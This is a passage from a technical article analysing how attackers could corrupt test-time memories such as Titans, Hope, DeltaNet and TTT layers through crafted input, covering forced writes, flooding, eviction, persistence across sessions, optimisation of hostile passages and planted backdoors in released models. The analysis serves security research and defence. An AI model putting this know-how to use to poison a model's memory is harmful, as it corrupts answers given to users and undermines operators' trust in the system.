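# Attacks on test-time memories that write surprising input into their weights

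## How a test-time memory writes its input into weights, and what an attacker controls

A test-time memory is a part of a neural network whose weights change in response to input while the network is in use. Most language models have no such part. Training fixes their weights, and they handle new text through attention, which compares the current token (a word or a piece of one) with every earlier token in view. Attention is accurate, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models avoid this growth by compressing the past into a store of fixed size, and in some recent ones the store is a small model that takes a training step on each token. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed the design central to this subject. It draws on the idea from psychology that people remember events that violate their expectations, so the memory changes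 its weights most where its own prediction was worst.

The same rule lets outsiders influence the memory. Language models read documents, web pages and messages from strangers, and in a Titans-style model that text determines both what is written into the weights and how strongly. Someone who controls part of the input might try to make a single passage dominate the memory, fill the memory with junk, or erase what an earlier passage stored. No one has tested these attacks directly yet, so the evidence for and against them has to come from the update equations, attack experiments on related systems, and measurements of how such memories behave on ordinary text.

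### Keys, values and the two loops

An associative memory returns one item when given another, as a face brings back a name. In a neural network, both items are vectors (lists of numbers). The cue is the *key*, k, and the content associated with it is the *value*, v. The simplest memory is a matrix M, which returns Mk when given k. If the memory holds the pair well, Mk is close to v. The difference, r = v − Mk, is the *residual*.

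The model computes its own keys and values. In Titans, each token reaches the memory as a vector x, and two learned matrices turn x into a key k and a value v. A third matrix produces the query q, which the model uses to read from the memory. As a simplified example, a key could stand for "delivery date in this contract" and its value for "3 March", though real keys are directions in a high-dimensional space and may not have a meaning a person could name.

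Such a model learns in two loops. The *inner loop* updates M step by step while the model reads. The *outer loop* is ordinary training, which happens beforehand and sets everything else, including the matrices that make keys and values and the gates that control writing. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues) points out that the inner loop treats those matrices as frozen. An attacker who only supplies text after release can therefore affect only the inner loop.

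The outer loop still matters to that attacker because it determined how the gates respond to text. The Titans models learned from 15 to 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Training rewarded writes that helped predict those pages, but it didn't reward gates for resisting hostile input. How the gates respond to text written to exploit them depends on how that training generalises, and the equations alone aren't enough to predict it.

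### From additive writes to Titans

The oldest of the rules is additive linear attention, which simply piles each new pair on top of what the memory already holds:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that returns vₜ when multiplied by kₜ, if kₜ has length one. The write does not depend on what the memory already contains, so if the same pair arrives twice, the memory stores it twice and returns 2v. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting failure. Because the matrix has a fixed size, stored pairs increasingly interfere, and a read at one key picks up fragments of other pairs.

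*Nested Learning* derives this rule as one step of gradient descent on the loss −⟨Mk, v⟩, which rewards the memory for returning something that points the same way as v. The gradient of that loss with respect to M is −vkᵀ. Because M does not appear in the gradient, the size of the write cannot depend on how surprising v is, given what the memory already returns for k.

The delta rule, which DeltaNet uses, brings the expectation back in. It reads the memory at the new key first and writes only the residual:

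Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The *effective step* β lies between 0 and 1 and gives the fraction of the residual that one write removes. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one at that key, and writing the same pair again changes nothing. This interpretation of β requires keys of length one. *KDA+* (2026), a study of instability in such memories, assumes this throughout, and Titans enforces it by normalising its keys.

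DeltaNet can correct an association but cannot clear out stale ones in bulk. Gated DeltaNet adds a *forget gate*, α, the fraction of the whole memory that each step erases:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Many papers, including that of Cerruti and colleagues, use α for the fraction kept, so formulas need converting before they can be compared. A single value of α shrinks every stored association, whether or not it relates to the current token. Kimi Delta Attention instead uses a separate decay for each channel of the key, and Gated DeltaNet-2 also splits β into one gate for erasing and another for writing. RWKV-7, a recurrent language model, uses what *SANE* (2026) calls a generalised delta rule, with its own per-channel decay and an input-dependent learning rate.

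Test-time-training (TTT) layers, which Sun and colleagues introduced in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), state the idea more generally. The memory is any small network with a loss ℓ, and writing means a gradient step on that loss:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ)

Here θ is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. For a matrix memory with the squared loss ‖Mk − v‖², the gradient is −2rkᵀ, so the step adds 2θrkᵀ. The simplest TTT layer is therefore the delta rule with β = 2θ. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) places Titans in the same class, as a fast memory that the model optimises online against an internal objective.

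Titans uses the squared loss and adds momentum and forgetting:

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient *surprise*. The *write gate* θ scales the gradient's contribution to the update S, and the *surprise momentum* η is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. They include momentum because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising steps, causing the memory to miss important material that comes after them.

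Two details of the rule affect later calculations. The memory in Titans may be a network of several layers, and then no fixed fraction of the residual disappears per write; β = 2θ is exact only for a matrix memory. Titans also takes its gradient at the old memory, whereas Gated DeltaNet shrinks the memory first and then computes the residual. Suppose a token sets α = 1 and β = 1. Gated DeltaNet ends with the new value at that key. The Titans equations, for a matrix memory without momentum, leave the new value minus the old prediction, so a full erasure combined with a full write does not store the value cleanly. (In practice Titans computes gradients for a whole chunk of tokens from the memory as it stood at the chunk's start.)

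### One write in numbers

Suppose the value is a single number and the key has two entries, so the memory is a row of two weights, initially M = (3, 1). A token arrives with key k = (1, 0) and value v = 5. The memory returns 3, so the residual is 2, the loss is 4, and the gradient is (−4, 0). With θ = 0.25, the step adds (1, 0), and the memory becomes (4, 1). A read at the same key now returns 4, so the step has removed half of the residual, which matches β = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

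The write also changes the values read at other keys, which is called a *key collision*. A read at (0.6, 0.8) returned 2.6 before the write and returns 3.2 after it, because that key points partly in the same direction as the written key.

With the other gates on, suppose the forget gate is α = 0.1, the previous update was (0, 0.4), and η = 0.5. The new update is S = (0, 0.2) + (1, 0) = (1, 0.2). The memory keeps nine-tenths of (3, 1), which is (2.7, 0.9), and adding S brings it to (3.7, 1.1). The second weight has lost 0.1 to forgetting and gained 0.2 from an earlier token. Even if the next token had a residual of zero, the memory would still change, because half of S carries over.

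In the plain case with β = 0.5, a token with v = 3.02 has a residual of 0.02 and moves the first weight by 0.01. If only the value changes, to v = 23, the residual is 20 and the weight moves by 10. The second write is a thousand times as large as the first, but even the small residual changes the weight.

The gate is soft, meaning that the equations contain no threshold below which the memory skips a token. A token leaves the memory unchanged only if its gradient or its write gate is zero, no momentum is left over, and nothing is forgotten. An attacker therefore doesn't have to exceed a threshold of surprise, and small writes can add up. Storage isn't permanent, because every later forget gate shrinks what was written. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, describes the process more loosely, saying that the model can skip an expected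 word such as "cat" but must permanently store a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. The same post describes YAAD, a variant whose Huber loss reacts less to outliers.

Surprise in this sense is different from a language model's surprisal, which measures how improbable the next word was. A rare word produces a small gradient if the memory already returns its value vector when given its key, and a common word produces a large one if the memory returns something else. So text that looks bizarre to a reader, or has high perplexity under the model as a whole, does not necessarily cause a large write.

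The gates also depend on the input. In the Titans experiments, θ, η and α are all functions of the current token. For DeltaNet and its successors, Cerruti and colleagues write β as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, which keeps it strictly between 0 and 1. So whoever chooses the text influences the key, the value, the step size, the amount of momentum and the amount of forgetting. The attacker cannot set these five independently, because they are all fixed functions of the same vector x. Training may have taught the write gate to close on a token that produces a huge residual. Whether any ordinary-looking text produces both a large residual and an open gate has to be tested on each trained model.

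### Where the memory sits, in Titans and in Hope

Titans attaches the memory to attention in three ways. The differences bear on how directly an attacker's words reach the weights.

In *memory as a context*, the model cuts the text into segments. It uses each segment to query the old memory, then runs attention over the retrieved material, the segment itself and a few fixed vectors that hold knowledge about the task. The model writes the output of attention into the memory. Behrouz and colleagues argue that attention helps the memory store only the useful part of a segment, but their claim is about ordinary text. A hostile passage also takes part in attention, so it can alter what the model writes for the surrounding text in the same segment.

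*Memory as a gate* runs two branches in parallel. One feeds the input directly into the memory, the other applies attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, and a gate combines their outputs. Recent text can therefore also reach the output without passing through the memory, so damage to the memory should hurt most for content that has already left the window. In *memory as a layer*, the input passes through the memory first, and attention then operates on the memory's output. Behrouz and colleagues also test the memory without attention.

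Even where the input goes directly to the memory, an attacker controls x only indirectly, by picking words from a vocabulary. The frozen layers then compute the keys and values from those words. A token's vector in the middle of a network already reflects the tokens around it, and Titans also mixes neighbouring positions by applying a short convolution after computing keys, values and queries.

The Titans experiments use small models, in four sizes from 170 million to 760 million parameters, trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. But Behrouz and colleagues report retrieval tests with contexts of more than two million tokens, which can hold a lot of text that nobody has checked.

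*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Hope, a successor from the same group, as a proof of concept and a variant of Titans. First, Hope modifies more of itself. The matrices that make keys and values stay fixed during use in Titans, but Hope turns them into memories as well. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, counts five coupled memories, which hold content, generate keys, generate values, and govern the learning rate and retention. Second, Hope adds a *continuum memory system*, a chain of small networks that update at different rates. A network with period C gathers error signals over C steps and then applies them all at once. The longer version of *Nested Learning* (2025) describes the two parts as complementary, because the self-modifying part has little capacity and a complex learning rule, while the continuum memory system has large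 capacity and a simple rule.

Both changes seem to give an attacker more options, though this is an inference from the design. In Titans, a hostile passage can alter what the memory holds. In Hope, it might also alter how the model turns later, innocent text into keys, or how strongly it writes that text, and a slow block might keep a trace of the passage after the fast memory no longer holds it. *VisionHOPE* reports that the unconstrained update creates a stability barrier in vision and adds step-size control to overcome it, which suggests that the coupling is delicate even without an attacker. The published language results for Hope go up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, where it scores slightly better than Titans on one standard text collection (perplexity 15.11 against 15.60; lower is better). These tests measure performance and do not address hostile input.

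### The threat model

The weakest realistic attacker is someone who writes a document. A user asks a model to summarise a contract or browse a set of web pages, and one of the texts contains a passage written to target the memory. *Hidden in Memory* studies this route for assistants that keep written notes about their users. A document, web page or code repository causes the assistant to store a false note, which may resurface several conversations later. Those notes are plain text rather than weights, but an attack on weights would be delivered the same way.

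The user can also be the attacker. A user controls the whole prompt, including its order, and can try again after seeing the answer. Erasing a memory that belongs only to that user mostly harms the user, so the attack makes sense only if it aims to get around the model's own restrictions or if the memory also contains other people's text.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can compute which words would produce a large residual, an open write gate or a strong forget gate. A *black-box* attacker can only send input and look at the output. The author of a web page may have even less access, because someone else runs the model and the author never sees the output. But if the target uses an open-weight model, the attacker can download a copy, tune the passage against it and then publish the passage.

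How long the memory lasts matters at least as much. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studies models that fine-tune themselves on a request before answering it, and describes resetting the weights after each answer as standard practice. A recurrent memory that starts every sequence from the same initial state is similarly protected, because whatever the attacker wrote disappears when the sequence ends. But a sequence can be an entire working session with dozens of documents, and the reset offers no protection during that session. If a provider carried the memory over to the user's next session, the attacker's changes would persist. If several users shared a memory, one of them could write into the model that answers the others.

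Deleting the offending text does not undo an attack once the model has read it. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) shows this for the stored keys and values of ordinary attention. An adversarial input kept its effect after the researchers removed it from the context, as long as they kept the state computed from it. The effect vanished when they rebuilt that state without the input. The same reasoning applies to a weight memory, because every later update starts from the altered weights. A clean recovery requires restoring a copy of the weights from before the attack or reading the remaining text again from the start.

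Three goals cover most of what an attacker could want from the memory itself. A *forced write* makes one input change the memory strongly, so that later reads return the attacker's content or a distorted version of someone else's. *Flooding* uses up the memory's capacity with many writes, which can each be small. *Eviction* erases earlier content, either by driving up the forget gate or by writing over the keys where that content is stored. The order of inputs constrains all three. Eviction only works on content the model has already read, so the hostile passage has to come after its target, while a forced write has to come before the question whose answer it is meant to corrupt. A user can arrange this order, but the author of a web page usually can't control it.

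The writes described so far happen while the model is in use. In a backdoor attack, someone changes the model before the victim loads it. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the stored memory parameters of language models that look up learned values in large tables. In a controlled model of 14.2 million parameters, the trigger phrase produced the attacker's chosen output 96.6% of the time, against 0.1% for matched inputs without the trigger. They repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model, by altering 0.019% of its parameters, and obtained harmful completions on 47.8% of the prompts in one benchmark and 64.0% in another. Unlike an attack on a test-time memory, this one does not depend on the model learning while it reads. The attacker needs white-box access and a way to get the altered file accepted. An integrity check before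 loading can catch the tampering, but it would not detect a write made in use, which leaves the distributed file unchanged.

### Released models and published attacks

As of late 2026, several released open-weight models use delta-rule memories, usually alternating with ordinary attention. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 full-attention layers (*CRANE*, 2026). Its successor family, Qwen3.5, keeps the same three-to-one ratio, from the 4-billion-parameter model examined in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) to the 397-billion-parameter model in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The largest has 45 layers with a delta-rule memory and 15 with full attention. Kimi Linear replaces most of its attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Other released models may well use delta-rule memories too.

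These models write residuals into a matrix at test time, so a basic form of surprise-weighted writing is already in use. They lack Titans' momentum and multi-layer memory, and their remaining attention layers give them another way to find earlier text.

The more elaborate published designs, Titans and Hope, are research prototypes, and it is uncertain whether any released product contains one of them or a TTT layer. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), TTT has been slow to enter large language models because it often requires special recurrent layers and expensive training from scratch, and because updating after every token makes poor use of parallel hardware. The paper builds on In-Place TTT, a method that aims to remove both obstacles, so large language models may yet adopt TTT.

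Ten searches of the preprint literature and one of the wider web, on 4 December 2026, found no published attack on a Titans, TTT-layer or delta-rule memory itself. The searches may have missed published work, and they would not have found a company's internal tests. The closest work on a recurrent memory is *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which targets a model that stores past input in a hidden state with a different update rule. The closest work on a language model that learns while in use is *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which used only chat messages to steer a small set of added weights. The service updated those weights more strongly on poorly predicted text and kept them for the rest of the session.

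## What the equations say about forcing a large write

The size of a single write follows from the delta rule. When a token arrives with key k and value v, the rule adds the matrix βrkᵀ to the memory, where r = v − Mk is the residual. A common measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a product of two vectors this norm is the product of their lengths, so with a key of length one

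‖ΔM‖ = β‖r‖

The same number, β‖r‖, limits how far one write can change a read. A query q that returned Mq before the write returns Mq + β(k·q)r after it. For unit vectors k and q, the dot product k·q is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the change reaches its limit when q = k.

The relation β = 2θ depends on how a paper scales the loss. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses half the squared error as the TTT loss, so β = θ.

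A multi-layer memory has no formula this simple, but its last layer has a similar one. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that if the last layer is linear without a bias term, a gradient step changes it by the outer product of the gradient at the output and φ(k), the hidden features that the earlier layers compute from the key. With the Titans loss and no momentum, that write has size 2θ‖r‖‖φ(k)‖. Normalising k does not fix the length of φ(k), so two keys with the same residual and the same gate can still cause writes of different sizes.

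### Three levers and a ceiling

An attacker can try to influence the key, the value and the write gate in the formula. The key determines where in memory the write goes, and therefore the prediction Mk that the value has to differ from for the write to be large. The value determines the size of that difference, and the write gate sets the fraction of it that is written.

If no value is longer than V, and the memory returns nothing longer than R for a unit key, the residual cannot exceed V + R, and no write can exceed that sum times the largest β. When the memory already returns a vector of length V, an attacker gets the largest residual, 2V, by supplying a value of the same length that points the opposite way. Bounding the values would therefore rule out the earlier example in which a value jumped from 3.02 to 23 and the write grew a thousandfold.

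Manipulating the gate, β, probably gives an attacker the least scope to enlarge a write. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) reports that β in Gated DeltaNet averages about 0.5 across model widths, with many tokens triggering strong writes. Since β cannot exceed 1, opening the gate completely makes a write at most about twice as large as it would be at that average. The increase could be much larger for a token whose gate would otherwise stay nearly shut.

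R is the weak point in the bound because it depends on what the memory has already read. Suppose values are single numbers between −1 and 1, keys have two entries, β = 1 and nothing is forgotten. Writing 1 at the key (1, 0) and then 1 at (0, 1) gives the memory (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41. If each later write puts 1 at a key at right angles to the current memory, the prediction there is zero, so the write removes nothing and adds 1 to the memory's squared length. After t writes in total, the length is √t. After four, it is 2, and a read along the memory's own direction returns 2, although no value written was above 1. Writing −1 there produces a residual of size 3, whereas two opposite values alone would give 2.

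This construction needs finer control over keys than text is likely to allow, and forgetting a fixed fraction at each step would stop the growth. A more direct remedy is to confine the weights to a ball of fixed radius. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which gives a general framework for such memories, suggests this to avoid infinite values and unstable training. It would also fix the value of R. Gradient clipping would limit the size of the write.

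The published description of Titans is not detailed enough to determine the exact ceiling on the size of a write. Behrouz and colleagues normalise queries and keys but describe no such step for values, and their equations put no upper limit on θ. They also omit some details of normalisation for simplicity. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that the original description leaves parts of the architecture ambiguous. The owner of a trained copy could estimate its practical ceiling by measuring value lengths and gates.

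### Repetition and contradiction

Suppose an attacker finds a pair with a large residual and simply repeats it. After one write the memory returns Mk + βr at that key, so the new residual is (1 − β)r. After n writes it is

(1 − β)ⁿr

With β = 0.5, ten copies leave less than a thousandth of the original residual r. The writes add up to no more than r, so a thousand copies move the memory no further than a single write with β = 1. In an additive memory, the total has no such limit and grows with each copy.

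The argument requires β to stay between 0 and 2. Above 2, each write overshoots so far that the next residual is larger than the last. In *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, Swamynathan (2026) studied a small TTT model with an added cache. Keeping the learned step size inside its stable range and computing the updates at higher numerical precision removed a divergence in larger runs.

Repeated copies can increase the error even when β is moderate if the memory updates in blocks. *ParaTTT* explains that exact token-by-token updates of a multi-layer memory do not run well in parallel, so multi-layer TTT, like Titans, works in blocks. The update for each copy in a block is then computed without the effect of the others. For a matrix memory trained this way, b copies change the error from r to (1 − bβ)r. Eight copies with β = 0.5 leave −3r, three times the original error in the opposite direction,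 and a second block of eight leaves 9r. Training presumably produces step sizes that keep ordinary blocks stable, but ordinary blocks seldom contain the same key eight times. DeltaNet and its relatives avoid this problem because their memory is linear, so the parallel computation can reproduce the token-by-token result exactly.

An attacker who wants large writes to continue can also use contradiction. Let the value at one key alternate between +1 and −1, with β = 0.5 and a memory that starts at zero:

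| Token | Value | Returned before the write | Residual | Returned after the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.375 | −1.375 | −0.3125 |
| 5 | +1 | −0.3125 | +1.3125 | 0.34375 |
| Long run | ±1 | ∓1/3 | ±4/3 | ±1/3 |

When writes alternate between +1 and −1 and β = 0.5, the size of the residual settles at 4/3. Suppose the memory swings between −a and a. Writing +1 then moves it from −a to a, so a = −a + β(1 + a), which gives a = β/(2 − β) and a residual of 1 + a = 2/(2 − β). At β = 0.5, these are 1/3 and 4/3. Over the first ten tokens, the sizes of the alternating writes add up to about 6.6, compared with less than 1 for ten identical writes.

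Yet the alternating writes mostly cancel. The memory never moves more than 0.5 from where it began, and in the long run it returns a third of whichever value came last. This would do damage if the key had held something useful, but the attacker could have erased that content with fewer tokens. Ten copies of one false value, by contrast, produce hardly any surprise by the end but leave that value almost perfectly stored.

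To alternate in a real model, the attacker would need two pieces of text that produce nearly the same key but very different values. Conflicting statements about one subject might work if the trained projections encode the subject in the key and the claim in the value. Ordinary documents also contain such conflicts, such as a price that changes several times.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate gates for erasing and writing. In a scalar version, each step erases a fraction b of the old value and adds a fraction w of the new value v, so repeating v drives the memory towards (w/b)v. If b and w differ, the residual between v and the memory does not shrink to zero. An attacker might also find text that causes strong erasing and almost no writing.

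### Inner loss is not next-word surprisal

Every memory layer in a Titans-style model has its own inner loss, whereas next-token surprisal is a single number for the whole model's prediction. Next-token surprisal is therefore the wrong measure for finding text that is surprising to the memory.

Despite its name, Swamynathan's surprisal-aware residual test-time training (SR-TTT) flagged tokens by their inner reconstruction loss. That loss does track the size of the gradient. For a matrix memory with unit keys and the Titans loss ℓ, the gradient's length is exactly 2√ℓ. Swamynathan also found that early in a sequence, before the memory has adapted, all tokens have high inner loss, so an unusual token barely stands out. The models had only 15.8 million parameters, and Swamynathan suggests measuring whether the same holds in Titans.

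Liu and colleagues separate two families of TTT layer. In one, the inner loop fits values to keys, as in Titans. In the other, called end-to-end, it reduces the final task loss, which for a language model is next-token surprisal. An attacker looking for inputs that force a large write in the second family could sensibly start with improbable text. The chat service in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* similarly updated more strongly on poorly predicted text.

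Even a correctly measured inner loss may be a poor guide to performance. When Liu and colleagues ran extra inner steps on trained models, the inner loss fell but performance got worse, both in language modelling and in generating new views of a scene. They also retrained models with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that each update worsened the fit between keys and values. The language model reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. They attribute these results to the layers mixing features rather than storing and retrieving key-value pairs.

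The ascent result alone does not fully support that conclusion for Titans. Because the team retrained the models from scratch, the other layers could adapt to the reversed sign. The language model, LaCT, also uses an inner-product loss, for which reversing the gradient is the same as reversing the sign of the loss. Still, the results weaken the idea that an attacker simply replaces one stored answer with another. A hostile write changes the layer's output, but the layers above may not use that output as the new value stored for a key.

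### The attack as an optimisation over future behaviour

What an attacker wants is a change in what the model does later, after the passage has gone by. Write a₁ … aₙ for the tokens of the passage, U for the memory's update rule and H for the harm done by a later answer. The problem is then

maximise E[ Σ H(later answers) ] over a₁ … aₙ, subject to Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The expectation is over the text and questions that may follow, which the attacker usually doesn't know. Further constraints limit the passage's length and position, and may require it to look normal to a human.

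Researchers worked out this form of the problem before Titans existed, while studying how to poison online learners, which update on one example at a time. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on streams of 400 examples. Their white-box attacker knows the whole stream and may alter a limited number of examples. Each altered example must stay inside a bounded set, so the attacker cannot succeed with one enormous input. To find the best alteration, Wang and Chaudhuri use the chain rule to calculate how changing one example affects every later state of the classifier.

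They consider two settings: *semi-online*, where only the classifier at the end of the stream matters, and *fully-online*, where harm counts at every step. Attacks that exploited the order of the data beat an attack that ignored it on all but the synthetic dataset, and the best positions to attack depended on the setting. With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream and fully-online attacks mostly on its beginning. When the learning rate fell quickly, both concentrated on the beginning, where each example still had a large effect.

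The Titans write gate depends on the token and doesn't follow a decreasing schedule, so the constant rate is the closer comparison. If the constant-rate result carries over, an attacker would place a passage shortly before the question to corrupt one answer, or early in the session to disrupt all of it. This extrapolates from linear classifiers to a much more complicated system.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the future data. It treats the attack as a control problem, in which each altered example steers the learner's state. The attacker plans ahead using examples drawn from an estimate of the coming data. In the simplest test, the victim tracks the centres of two clusters near −1 and +1, and the attacker wants to hold them at −3 and +3. The attacker's score combines the distance from those targets with the size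 of the alterations, and lower is better. With no attack, the score was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who considered only the current step, reached 3,372. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced the score to 1,265, almost equal to the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all future data.

The greedy attacker thus achieved only about a ninth of the reduction that planning did. In all ten experiments with real data, it did barely better than no attack. The planners made large changes to the data early on to move the model quickly, and then needed only small corrections to keep it there. The greedy attacker failed because it altered the data too little, so these results don't directly test an attacker who maximises each write, but they do show how much an attacker can miss by optimising one step at a time.

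Zhang and colleagues' attacker can also alter every example and observe the learner as it learns. Someone who publishes a web page has to write the whole passage in advance and guess what text will surround it. A user in a live session is closer to the attacker they model.

Maximising the gradient norm reduces this problem to one easily computed number. The norm is only a proxy for harm, because later tokens alter what was written. *WriteSAE* (2026), a method for interpreting the states of recurrent models, gives the rule for how this happens in Gated DeltaNet. Each later token's forget gate shrinks an injected change, and its write removes a fraction β of the part of the change that lies along that token's key. A later query then reads the remainder, and the model's output layers turn it into a change in word probabilities.

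If a write of size 1 is followed by a hundred tokens that each shrink the memory by 1% and one token with the same key and β = 0.5, a query that overlaps with the key by half (k·q = 0.5) sees the read change by about 0.09. After the same forgetting, a write half as large changes the read by about 0.18, twice as much, if no later key overlaps with its key and the query matches it exactly. The mismatch between keys and queries may be large in practice. Liu and colleagues plotted both for a trained LaCT model that generates views of a scene, and found that they occupy clearly different regions.

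The size of a write also doesn't indicate what it contains. A startling but true sentence may cause a large write and improve the model's later answers. In experiments on image classifiers that adapt in use, random images did little harm. The proxy is most useful for finding candidate passages, but the attacker then has to test how they affect later answers.

### Why the search is hard

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, like Zhang and colleagues', can change any feature of an example by any amount. An attacker who writes text can only swap one token for another. The gradient may indicate that a token's vector should move slightly in some direction, but the replacement's vector may be far away. Titans uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token passages. An attacker can't search them all, but only needs to find one that works well enough.

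A white-box attacker can use gradients to estimate how each input token affects later answers. *ParaTTT* describes how developers train the projections, gates and learning rates of a TTT layer by sending gradients backwards through the inner updates. The attacker can run the same computation and take the gradient with respect to the input. This requires a lot of computation when passages are long and updates are repeated, and the attacker must still use the result to choose real tokens. A black-box attacker must estimate each token's effect from the model's answers alone.

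A model with many memory layers computes a different key, value and gate for the same token in each layer, so a substitution that enlarges the write in one layer may shrink it in another. In the variant of Titans that uses memory as a context, attention runs before the write. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, so one extreme token gets diluted unless it draws most of the attention. An attacker might get around this by making a hostile token attract attention, but the passage would have to do that as well as enlarge the write.

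The gates' response to such a passage is the hardest part to predict. Automated searches over tokens often produce gibberish, and a gate trained on educational web pages may have learned to close on it, since storing noise rarely helps to predict the next sentence. The gate could also have learned to stay open, because the rare strings on those pages are often names, formulas and codes that come up again later, so storing them helps prediction.

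The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of model. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines a network that passes each token through the same block several times, with a gate that controls how much of the block's output the network uses. The gate opened more for content words such as "man" and "sat" than for "the" and "by", and in code it opened more for identifiers and operators than for keywords. So a gate can learn to sort tokens by type without being explicitly trained to. But this gate controls changes to a token's own vector, not writes to a test-time memory, and the examples were ordinary text and code.

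Three searches of the preprint literature found no measurement of which tokens produce the largest inner gradients in a trained memory. Researchers could make one without much difficulty by running an open-weight model with Gated DeltaNet layers on ordinary prose, contradictory statements and random strings, and recording β and ‖r‖ for every token and layer. If β falls sharply on the random strings while ‖r‖ rises, the gates already offer some protection against crude attacks. If both rise, even an untuned passage could force large writes.

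## Capacity limits and key collisions: flooding against targeted erasure

A write damages earlier content only where its key overlaps with that content's keys. An attacker who wants to destroy a stored association can write at many keys and let small overlaps add up, or look for a single key with a large overlap. The number of writes the first approach needs depends on the memory's capacity.

### The limit of d associations

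Suppose each key has d entries and a matrix M should return exactly vᵢ when given the key kᵢ. Some matrix does this for any choice of values if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most d keys can be independent. Once M stores d independent keys, any further key is a weighted sum of them, and because M is linear, it returns the same weighted sum of their values. For example, if a two-dimensional memory returns 3 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), it must return 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 at (0.6, 0.8). Storing any other value there changes the output for at least one of the first two keys.

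Additive memories return values exactly only if the keys are at right angles to each other, not just independent, and d dimensions have room for at most d such keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) derived this limit and tested it. With 64-dimensional keys, errors began at about 60 pairs. When the keys were expanded to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at about that many pairs.

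The limit applies to each memory matrix separately. A large model has many matrices, spread across its layers and the parallel units within each layer (*heads*). Having many doesn't protect the model from a flood, because every token writes to all of them at once.

### How the two rules fail

When an additive memory is overfull, the stored values are still there but the model can't pick them out. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, write the read at an old key as

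Mkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. The stored value vⱼ keeps its full strength however many pairs arrive. But for random unit keys the squared overlap (kᵢ·kⱼ)² averages 1/d, so n other values of length one add noise with a typical length of √(n/d). At n = d the noise is as long as the value, for old and new pairs alike.

The delta rule instead loses its oldest content first. A write with β = 1 stores the newest pair exactly, and each write removes part of what overlapping older keys return. This is a clear advantage on long text. When Schlag and colleagues trained language models without cutting off the context, ordinary text overloaded the additive memory, which had a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 27.8.

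A recent test in *DeltaNet-PC* (Morrill and Zemel, 2026) points the other way. The model stored sequences of 256 tokens in a 256-dimensional memory and then had to recall the whole sequence. After training, the additive rule recalled 66% of tokens and the delta rule 26%, while guessing would recall 10%. The test probably exaggerates the delta rule's weakness, because the rule used β = 1 for every write and recall seems to start with the oldest pairs, which later writes have eroded most. The model also builds each key from its previous answer, so an early mistake leads to later ones. On a different test, which required recalling the value for a given key, a DeltaNet with a learned write gate reached perfect accuracy.

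### A flood of random keys

The rate at which a delta-rule memory fades is easy to calculate if the attacker's keys are random. A write at key k with value v changes the read at an old key k₀ by β(k·k₀)(v − Mk). If k is equally likely to point in any direction, and v doesn't depend on it, then (k·k₀)v averages zero and (k·k₀)Mk averages Mk₀/d. The write therefore multiplies the expected read by 1 − β/d, and after n writes the expected fraction left is

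(1 − β/d)ⁿ

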